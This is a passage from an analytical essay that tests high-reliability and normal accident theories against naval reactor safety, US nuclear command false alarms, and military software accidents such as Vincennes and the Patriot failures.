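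According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only one at sea, Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The early boats were too primitive for a fair comparison, but the Navy also lost three in the 18 years after the Second World War, and at that rate it would have lost about ten since Thresher. Luck cannot plausibly explain the difference, though better sonar, navigation and training probably account for some of it. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine surfaced. SUBSAFE probably helped to save her, but it does not prevent navigation errors.

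### The Columbia board's comparison with NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, thought neither Perrow's theory nor high-reliability theory fully explained the accident, but it drew on both. It then compared NASA with organizations that seemed to manage similar risks better, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE.

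The most important difference was who could waive a safety rule. SUBSAFE managers could do so only with the agreement of people outside their chain of command. The shuttle programme controlled its own engineering and safety requirements, and it had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of its most critical components. Many of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority responsible for the requirements and all waivers.

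It also found that the Navy had studied NASA's failures more systematically than NASA had. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of the 1986 Challenger accident, and NASA had no comparable course. Naval Reactors also encouraged dissent, and when nobody objected to a proposal, its managers had to look harder for objections themselves.

This is the best outside testimony in the programme's favour, but the comparison was not neutral. The board was looking for good practice and chose an organization with a clean record as its example, as the Berkeley researchers had. Its chairman was a retired Navy admiral. NASA was also flying a few vehicles that never left the experimental stage, while the Navy ran dozens of similar reactors for decades. Copying the Navy's separation of powers would not give NASA the Navy's thousands of reactor-years of operating experience.

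### Culture or simple technology

Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued in a 1995 journal article on nuclear submarines that culture is a source of reliability Perrow had neglected. Soule cites them on two features of that culture, senior leaders' involvement in the details of operations, training and maintenance, and decentralized decision-making. This is a different answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority from the one on the flight deck. Headquarters decides slow matters such as design and procedure, and a trained crew far from any help handles urgent ones, so central and local authority seldom compete.

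The other explanation is that the reactors are easier to operate safely. In a pressurized-water reactor, water slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. If the water heats up, it expands and slows fewer of them, so the reaction weakens by itself. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program calls its reactors "relatively uncomplicated" and says they can handle changes in operating conditions without immediate action by the crew. Tightly coupled systems do not have this slack. Perrow put nuclear plants in the most dangerous corner of his chart, but a small, self-stabilizing reactor surrounded by seawater belongs some distance from it, so his theory would predict fewer system accidents.

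The plant is complex in some respects. It must withstand battle shock and rapid changes of power in a cramped hull, and Perrow counts close proximity as a source of complexity. Houston told the Senate that naval propulsion is "incredibly complex and unforgiving". Officials have reason to stress complexity when they ask for money and simplicity when they reassure the public, so neither description settles how complex the plant is.

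Two accidents show that neither a simple reactor nor the US Navy's preferred type is enough to prevent disaster. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. It was simpler than any submarine plant, but its design allowed a single rod to start a runaway reaction, and the Army kept running it although the rods had been sticking. Later that year a coolant pipe failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, which used pressurized water, as the US Navy preferred, but had no backup cooling system. Eight men died of radiation within weeks.

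Good people are not enough to ensure reliability either. All four operators in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began had trained in the nuclear Navy. They had learned never to let the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, fill with water, so when it appeared to be filling, they cut back the emergency cooling. Following that rule does much less harm in a small reactor, which produces far less heat after shutdown.

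Naval Reactors is unusual because it both chooses the machine and trains the people who must cope with it, and has the authority to refuse a machine they could not cope with. Its culture matters at least as much in the design office as in the engine room. On this view, the record supports both the Berkeley group's belief in organizations and Perrow's remedy of redesign, but it is weak evidence that attentive people can master a system that stays complex. Rickover warned the House subcommittee against singling out one element as the key, since each depended on all the others.

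### Cheating, leaks and secrecy

The programme's training and examinations have sometimes failed. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and forged the records. In 2010 it found that crew members of USS Memphis had cheated on qualification examinations. In the worst case, discovered in 2014, instructors at the training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had shared answers to an examination for at least seven years. The Navy removed at least 34 of them.

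These cases count against the idea that the programme's many audits catch problems early. They also bear on the argument about technology, because seven years of compromised examinations led to no reactor accident. Either those who cheated knew enough anyway, or the design had enough safety margin to make up for what they didn't know.

The figures for radioactive discharges are reassuring, but most come from the Navy itself. According to the environmental report by Mueller and colleagues, all the Navy's ships and bases together have released under 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore since 1971, less than the natural radioactivity in the harbour water that one submarine displaces. Farther out, ships have released up to 0.4 curie a year since 1973. These totals exclude tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen, of which the Navy releases less than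 200 curies a year, nearly all far from shore. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that USS Houston had leaked traces of radioactivity, under half a millionth of a curie, for about two years without anyone noticing, including in Japanese ports.

State officials still take some samples, and their results agree with the Navy's. But the Environmental Protection Agency's most recent harbour surveys date from 2005. The best outside check on workers' exposure is a 14-month review by Congress's audit office, which concluded in 1991 that the laboratories measured doses accurately and that exposures were lower than at commercial nuclear plants.

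The programme's 2025 overview cites four health studies of submariners and shipyard workers, none of which linked cancer to radiation, but the exposure report by Mueller and colleagues mentions another study, of a limited population, that found a slight rise in leukaemia risk with dose. It also records a laboratory worker who lost 65% of the hearing in one ear in 1955, after a radioactive particle lodged there for nine days. The same report states that no incident has met the federal threshold for a formal accident investigation, an external dose of 10 rem.

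Outsiders also cannot follow the programme's errors over time. Naval Reactors has repeatedly redefined a radiological "incident" to include smaller faults, so counts from different years are not comparable, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. Redefining incidents this way is good for keeping people alert, but it removes the trend that would show whether they are succeeding. Reactor designs and much of the operating data are classified, and the civilian regulator does not license the ships' reactors, so no independent researcher can repeat the analysis. Even the public overview has been irregular. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025) lists no edition for 2021 to 2024.

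### What caution costs

Houston (2024) asked Congress for $2.12 billion for fiscal 2025, or about $22 million for each operating reactor. That is only the Department of Energy's share, and the Navy pays separately for ships, crews and shipyards. The programme also has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it for demolishing old facilities.

The approach also takes a long time. Manufacturers need four to eight years to make a reactor plant's heavy components. Engineers began research and design for the Columbia-class missile submarine in fiscal 2010, and construction started in 2021. Houston says the reactor development now ending has taken more than two decades. Few software buyers, and especially few AI buyers, would wait that long.

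It is harder to estimate what the Navy gave up by not adopting a technology. The Soviet Navy put liquid-metal reactors in its Alfa-class submarines, which were small, highly automated and faster than any American boat. They were also difficult to maintain and had short careers, which suggests that Rickover gave up speed for a good reason. Richardson rejected a different change while he was director. Defense Daily's *Admiral Says No Military Value To Low-Enriched Uranium For Propulsion Reactors* reports his view that switching carriers to low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to turn into a bomb, was probably infeasible and would mean extra refuelling and higher costs. This caution also has a drawback for arms control, since the Navy continues to use weapons-usable uranium.

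The Navy has not always thought nuclear power worth the price. In the 1990s it retired its nuclear cruisers, which were expensive and complex to run compared with conventional ships, according to The War Zone's *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's Largest Mistakes* (2026). It now plans a nuclear-powered battleship that would reuse the reactor from its newest carriers (Exchange Monitor, 2026), as Rickover might have advised. The rest of the plan is less cautious. A House bill would spend $610 million on long-lead parts before the ship has been designed.

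## The case for normal accidents: US nuclear command and control

US nuclear command and control is the network of satellites, radars, computers, headquarters and crews that detects an attack and carries out the president's orders. No single office controls it as fully as Naval Reactors controls its reactors, from design to disposal. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning alone.

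### How Sagan designed his test

Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), gathered the claims of the Berkeley group and like-minded writers into a single "high reliability theory", set Perrow's theory beside it, and worked out where the two lead to opposite predictions. Borrie, in *A Limit to Safety*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces the list. The main points are:

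| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | the organization's first priority | one of several competing aims |
| **Redundancy** | makes a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | adds complexity, hides faults, encourages risk-taking |
| **Training** | constant drills keep operations reliable | nobody can train for what they have not imagined or cannot admit |
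| **Learning** | people learn by trial and error, and from simulations | denial, bad reporting and rewritten history prevent learning |

Sagan then used declassified records and interviews to see which of these patterns had occurred and whether they had affected safety. He thought nuclear command would be a hard test for Perrow's theory. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, national leaders gave preventing accidents a very high priority, and the armed forces could isolate, train and discipline their people in ways few employers can. If the problems Perrow described appeared even here, other organizations probably had them too.

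Sagan's design is better than that of the carrier studies in one respect, because he stated what each theory would lead him to find. But his choice of evidence was also one-sided. He searched the archives for close calls, just as the Berkeley researchers had looked for successes, and neither method gives an accident rate.

### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, US forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went one level higher. The alert caused several of the incidents Sagan found.

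At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews fitted nuclear warheads to the Atlas missiles around one that was awaiting a test flight. That missile kept its test warhead, and at 4 a.m. on 26 October the base launched it over the Pacific without further orders from Washington. Michael Krepon, who quotes Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), adds that Moscow fortunately had no warning satellite in orbit. He says the base commander may have wanted to send the Soviets a message, in which case the launch was reckless and does not support Perrow. Otherwise it fits his theory well, because the people running the test and the people running the alert each followed their own plan, and apparently nobody was responsible for considering how the two would look together.

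At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force was rushing its first Minuteman missiles into service. The rules required two control centres to agree on a launch, but only one was ready, so officers and contractors improvised a way to bypass the requirement for a second. According to Sagan, the crew could then have launched missiles without authorization from higher command.

The alarm at Volk Field, in Wisconsin, began when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, later found to be a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field, a wiring mistake set off the Klaxon for a Soviet attack instead, and pilots started the engines of interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. Sagan told Racket, for *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, that a commander checked with Duluth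 by phone and then sped onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the take-off.

MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* raises the possibility that the bear story is a tall tale, but also cites a pilot who remembered waiting on the tarmac and almost expecting missiles to arrive. The alarm wiring matters more to Sagan's argument than the bear does. Officers had also told the pilots to expect no practice alerts at DEFCON 3. This was a sensible precaution against confusion, but it removed their best reason to doubt the Klaxon.

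On 28 October, two days after the Vandenberg launch, operators of a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba because its missile-warning radars all faced north. Nothing exploded. The operators had confused a satellite coming over the horizon with a simulated launch from Cuba on a test tape that was running at the time. Radars in Texas and Alabama were meant to confirm or refute such reports, but neither was dependable during the crisis.

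### The bomber over Thule

SAC worried especially about the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, because if it went silent, headquarters could not tell a Soviet attack from a broken cable. In November 1961 SAC lost every line to NORAD and its warning radars at once. The lines were supposedly independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC alerted its bomber crews, then reached a B-52 flying near Thule, whose crew confirmed that the base was still there.

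SAC kept a bomber circling near Thule, the kind of backup that high-reliability theory recommends. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of the bomber on duty, and it crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan considered what headquarters would have seen if there had been a nuclear explosion. It would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, and the Air Force's nuclear blast sensors would have detected the explosion. All three signs would have pointed to a Soviet attack. The bomber protected SAC against a broken cable, but it also created a new way for one accident to make every check wrongly indicate an attack. Bomb designers had made such an explosion unlikely, and the Air Force stopped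 flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert soon afterwards. But apparently nobody had considered the possibility while the flights continued.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

By the 1970s computers at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, were combining satellite and radar data and sending the results to SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup command centre. On 9 November 1979 the screens showed 1,400 approaching Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. *False Alarm*, a Pentagon memorandum to President Carter, explains that the system was designed to pass such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

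According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers somehow passed into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. This is more worrying than the explanation in newspapers, which reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

The alarms of the following summer had a different cause. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message so they could check their lines. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began an investigation, but the fault was still there on 3 June.

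At 2:26 that morning SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more within seconds. In under two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD saw nothing wrong, because its own screens received the data by another route and it had no display showing what it was sending to others. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under standing procedures the conference also triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

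The officer was trying to end the alarm, but his call put another aircraft in the air. This is an example of tight coupling. Paul Bracken, a political scientist quoted by the Council for a Livable World, described the superpowers' warning systems as so closely linked that a disturbance in one part could spread and grow through the whole.

After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch the error. The error returned on 6 June, the program failed to stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown called the situation "very serious" in a memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), but he was confident that the system had enough safeguards to prevent an attack based on false data.

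In the best-known story from this period, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning telling him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* date it to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits the hour of the call and the numbers on the screens.

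### Redundancy can hide faults and create them

Sagan summarized his case in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995). His first point is that extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-mode failures in highly complex organizations.

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of false warnings. If the checks are independent, both will miss the same false warning in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a test program that feeds both. The shared cause defeats both checks in 0.001 of cases. The remaining misses, 0.009 for each check, are independent and coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of cases. Both checks therefore fail in 0.001081 of cases, or about 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times as often as if they were independent.

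Adding a third check of the same kind hardly helps. If the three were independent, all of them would miss the same false warning only once in a million. With the shared cause, all three miss about 1 in 1,000 (0.001 + 0.009³). The third check therefore prevents about one failure per 12,500 false warnings, and if it causes new failures more often than that, it makes the system less safe.

Both effects appear in the incidents. The relay station in Colorado was a shared cause that nobody had noticed, and the message that spread false warnings in 1980 was sent only to check the lines. Sagan adds that backups may encourage people to take risks. *On the Brink*, The American Scholar's review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, calls the general difficulty "the problem of redundancy problem".

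But the calculation also shows what makes redundancy effective. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and the radars track the missile itself, so few causes can produce false warnings from both. SAC also received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computers. In 1979 and 1980 officers compared these sources with the computers' output and concluded that there was no attack. Sagan's argument is strongest against checks that look separate on an organization chart but share a cable, a computer or an assumption.

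### Discipline does not remove conflicting interests

Perrow doubted that military discipline could substitute for the other conditions of safety, and Sagan looked for evidence. The people in charge of nuclear weapons want them to be safe, but they also want to keep them ready and to protect their budgets and their service's reputation. Borrie, who draws on Schlosser, reports that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted proposals from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, for extra safety devices in warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The government also kept ageing Titan missiles, which used hazardous liquid fuel, partly as bargaining chips in arms talks. In 1980 a Titan exploded in its silo in Arkansas after a technician dropped a tool that pierced its skin.

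Safety suffered at Malmstrom while officers were working hard to do what their superiors wanted, which was to get missiles on alert. Discipline makes people carry out whichever of the organization's aims has priority at the time. Sagan also found indiscipline, including drug and alcohol abuse among people who worked with the weapons, and he argued that strong loyalty to a unit can lead its members to cover up mistakes.

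Military organizations can give up some safety for readiness in good faith. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines. In a real attack the crews would have had only minutes to escape, and a force that waited for certainty might not have survived. Starting an engine also does not send a bomber to its target. Sagan's evidence is more damaging where the Air Force gave up safety for money or prestige than where it did so to survive an attack.

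### Blame gets in the way of learning

Officials blamed the 1979 false alarm on a wrong tape and the 1980 alarms on a 46-cent chip. Sagan thought this let them avoid the harder question of why a test program or a faulty chip could set off an alarm. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before November 1979, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the June 1980 alarms, the Pentagon approved one in under two months. Hart and Goldwater say approval normally took a year or more.

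Other evidence supports him. Until June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data from its own equipment, although its spokesmen thought the equipment produced such data two or three times a year. Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but would make the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". After the November alarm, a State Department briefing for NATO allies wrongly attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert.

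Still, the organization did learn something. NORAD sent up no fighters in June. Afterwards it added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line check, and SAC told its duty officers to compare the computer's warning with the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These changes went beyond replacing a chip and addressed the design. But they came after two public embarrassments, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony by Congress's auditors about five years later, reported that false events had not stopped. Blame and secrecy seem to have slowed learning without preventing it.

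### The exchange of 1994

In December 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on Sagan's book. Perrow welcomed the book and thought Sagan had brought accident theory "much closer to maturity", especially by giving more weight to group interests and power.

In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte denied that the Berkeley group had a theory promising safety to any well-managed organization. In a further reply to Perrow, he and Gene Rochlin also disputed that the two approaches were rivals, since studying how people keep a hazardous system working does not mean claiming that it can never fail. The correction is fair, and the carrier studies support it, but it makes the Berkeley position less useful for answering Sagan's question of whether nuclear weapons are safe enough.

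They also objected that normal accident theory cannot be falsified, since a defender can always say that the disaster is still to come. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, agreed that the theory appears unfalsifiable, but thought engineers should learn it anyway because society acts as if it were false. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, added that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that adding interests and power to it turns it into a different theory.

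Sagan's method partly answers this objection. A prediction that disaster will eventually occur is almost untestable, but he could test whether backups share hidden causes of failure, because he might have found that they did not. The answer is weaker for his material on organizational interests, because almost any organization has interests.

The other main objection was that near-misses show safeguards working. Hart and Goldwater had taken this view in 1980, when they wrote that "the total system worked properly" because people had recognized the machines' errors. Examining what ended each incident is one way to test this view.

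| Incident | Why it went no further |
|---|---|
| Vandenberg, 1962 | nobody stopped the launch, and Moscow had no warning satellite |
| Malmstrom, 1962 | the crew did not misuse the missiles |
| Volk Field, 1962 | an officer telephoned Duluth and blocked the take-off |
| Moorestown, 1962 | the predicted explosion never came |
| Thule, 1968 | the bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | officers compared the displays with the sensors |

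The objection holds for the last two rows, where planned safeguards worked. It is much weaker for 1962, when the outcome depended on improvisation, restraint and the absence of a Soviet satellite. This suggests that the system improved, as Perrow's critics would expect, but also that it was least safe during the 1962 crisis, when safety mattered most.

Sagan also replied that the later alarms happened when no crisis was under way. He thought officers might have been quicker to launch bombers if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false warning. Such a coincidence was possible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the circuit failed, a Soviet submarine near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles in a training exercise, which led to a separate threat assessment conference.

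### Eighty years without accidental nuclear war

The strongest evidence for the optimists is that accidental nuclear war has not happened in some 80 years. If each year counts as a trial, the rule of three puts the annual risk below 3/80, or 3.75%, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, one would expect such a war about every 27 years. The record also fits much smaller risks. The chance of 80 years without an accidental nuclear war would be 45% if the annual risk were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore favours the smaller figure by only about two to one. Over the next century, a 1% annual risk would mean a 63% chance of accidental nuclear war, and a 0.1% risk would mean a chance of about 10%.

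Even this weak conclusion rests on the false assumption that every year is equally dangerous. There was only one nuclear power until 1949 and there are now nine, warning times have shrunk from hours to minutes, and most of the danger probably falls in a few crises. Borrie reproduces a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use compiled in 2014 by Chatham House, a British research institute. Treating each incident, rather than each year, as a trial, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 21% for the chance that a given incident ends in war.

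The trials are not independent either. Four of the 13 incidents took place in October and November 1962, during or just after a single confrontation. Faults also persist from year to year. The wiring mistake at Volk Field could have gone unnoticed through any number of quiet years, because none would have tested the alarm. Counting those years makes the bound look tighter but does not show how the alarm would behave in a crisis.

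A bound on the average annual risk also does not limit the risk in a particular year. Borrie points out that Europe had gone about a century without a general war before August 1914. The same calculation that summer would have put the annual risk at about 3%, which would have been little help in judging the risk that July. A full-scale nuclear war might also leave nobody to count it, so anyone able to check the record would find it clean whether the risk had been small or large.

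Sagan concluded that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely indefinitely. This is reasonable because 80 years without a nuclear war is too short a record to show that the risk is acceptably low, though it does not show that the risk is high either. The incidents are better evidence because they reveal which safeguards could fail from the same cause.

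## A third view: accidents that begin in software design and procurement

The faulty circuit of 1980 could raise a false alarm only because engineers had used one format for both line checks and attack warnings. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that accident researchers neglect such design choices. In his view, both older theories look mainly at what armed forces do with a system after they receive it, and leave out the officials who ordered it and the contractors who wrote its software.

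This criticism fits the Berkeley group better than Perrow, who blamed accidents on system design and wanted systems redesigned. But Perrow mostly took a system's complexity as given, while Ding tries to explain how that complexity arises.

### The waterfall model

Ding's explanation centres on the waterfall model, the traditional way of developing military software. Officials first write down what the system must do. The contractor then designs it, writes the code, tests it and delivers it, finishing each stage before starting the next. Most users first see the system during testing. If they find a screen confusing, the contractor has to redesign it, then rewrite and retest the code, so many flaws remain. In iterative (or "agile") development, programmers deliver a small working version early, watch people use it, revise it and repeat.

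Ding describes three ways in which the waterfall model leads to accidents:

1. **Poor interfaces.** Contractors build displays and controls that are hard to use under pressure. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, told Ding that an insect landing on an early control panel for the Patriot air-defence system could have changed its settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it.
2. **Undiscovered weaknesses.** Programmers do not know how crews will really use the system, so nobody tests it under those conditions.
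3. **Known faults that are too costly to fix.** Testers or crews find a hazard, but only after a change to the basic design has become slow and expensive.

He cites an estimate that 70 to 90% of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. The figure goes back to a 1984 study of aircraft procurement, so it is at best a rough guide to modern software.

Most accidents have several causes, so Ding looks for evidence that only his theory would predict, such as a known fault that did not add complexity to the system and that training could not have fixed. He also asks whether poor contact between users and programmers produced the complexity or left crews unable to cope with it.

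### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was in Iranian waters after reports of gunboats attacking merchant ships. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and matches weapons to them largely automatically. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, although the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

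Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, a Vietnam veteran who worked for the contractor, RCA, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s, and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers had reasons to refuse, since the display had little room, more data might overload operators, and the radar beam was too broad for a dependable calculation. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe replied that the Navy's project officers had no experience operating such systems. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours.

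Congress's auditors finished the interviews for their review of Aegis in the March before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape their findings. They reported that the land test site could not fire missiles and that crews could guess during tests where and when a threat would appear.

Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, argued in a 1992 thesis that Aegis had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched it to a number entered by another ship, USS Sides. The computer reused 4474 for an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked about 4474, they got data on an aircraft that really was descending. If Dotterway is right, the case also gives some support to Perrow's theory, because it comes close to a system accident, in which reasonable automatic functions combined in a way the crew could not see.

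Her account also weakens the best-known part of Ding's case. An indicator attached to track 4474 would have correctly shown a descent, making the crew more confident in their mistaken belief. It would have helped only if they were watching the right aircraft and misreading its data, perhaps by confusing its decreasing distance with decreasing altitude. Ding's better argument is that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically and added an alert.

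The Berkeley researchers would look at the crew, who had little experience of using Aegis under stress. The officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a colleague, stuck notes on his screen. Ding replies that even an excellent crew might have struggled. That is plausible, but no other ship with Aegis has shot down an airliner, although USS Gettysburg, which also uses it, shot down an American jet in 2024. Ding notes that the official report names the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never names RCA. This is good evidence that investigators overlook contractors, but it does not show how much RCA contributed to the accident.

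### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the air base there but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment a crew switched it on. It converted that count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next, using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each conversion came out slightly low, and the error grew with the count.

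| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Error in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Once a battery had been running for about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the area its radar was checking. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had designed the Patriot for Europe, where batteries would move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but in Saudi Arabia they stayed put. The longer runs exposed a weakness in the clock that went undiscovered until 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Programmers released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26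 February, the day after the Scud strike there. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents showing that the software had been in Saudi Arabia since the 24th.

Nobody needed to wait for it. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, so a battery could run for 20 hours before the shift reached 50% and tracking failed. Army officials had these figures but did not do the calculation. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

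Dhahran is the clearest case of a known fault, but this one was not too costly to fix. Ding says that the accident was not "normal", since specialists understood its cause, and he seems right. His claim that a better organizational culture could not have prevented it is hard to accept. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis attached them and found the fault. The force that studied the system's performance more closely learned about the danger, much as the Berkeley group would expect.

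The main problem was that the Army did not get software changes to Patriot crews quickly enough or tell them plainly what to do in the meantime. Slow, sequential development mattered less, since the Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

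Ding counts these three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements, but in one of them the F-16 fired, not the Patriot. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* gives 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against Iraqi missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was therefore small, but two wrong targets in 11 is the more relevant figure for a commander deciding how far to trust the system.

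The faults had appeared in earlier tests and exercises. The board found that the radio system by which aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation in March 2000, and again in simulated engagements in April 2002. Testers also knew that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Army had neither corrected this fault nor included it in training when a battery mistook the Tornado for such a missile.

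In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, it made sense to let the computer run the battle. The Patriot operated in crowded airspace where targets were often ambiguous, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene.

The loss of the F/A-18 is the best evidence for Perrow's view, because a precaution introduced after an earlier accident contributed to it. After the Tornado, commanders put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby caused the first available one to fire.

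Ding blames the waterfall process, but Hawley's history shows that the Army also made bad choices after it had the system. When it first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, commanders chose to rely on that mode and trained crews to trust it. In 1992 Hawley could not persuade the Army to be more cautious. He is describing how his own advice was ignored, but the exercises of 2000 and 2002 support his account.

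Software may not have been the main cause of the Tornado's loss either. *Fact*, an article in The National Interest, cites Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote in his history of the air war that the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's own malfunctioning identification equipment.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Touch screens had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles, and in backup mode, stations in different parts of the ship could take control of the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller.

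This is probably Ding's best case about interfaces. The Navy did not consult its own human factors experts while modernizing the system. When it later asked crews, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls, which a few early trials with sailors would very likely have revealed.

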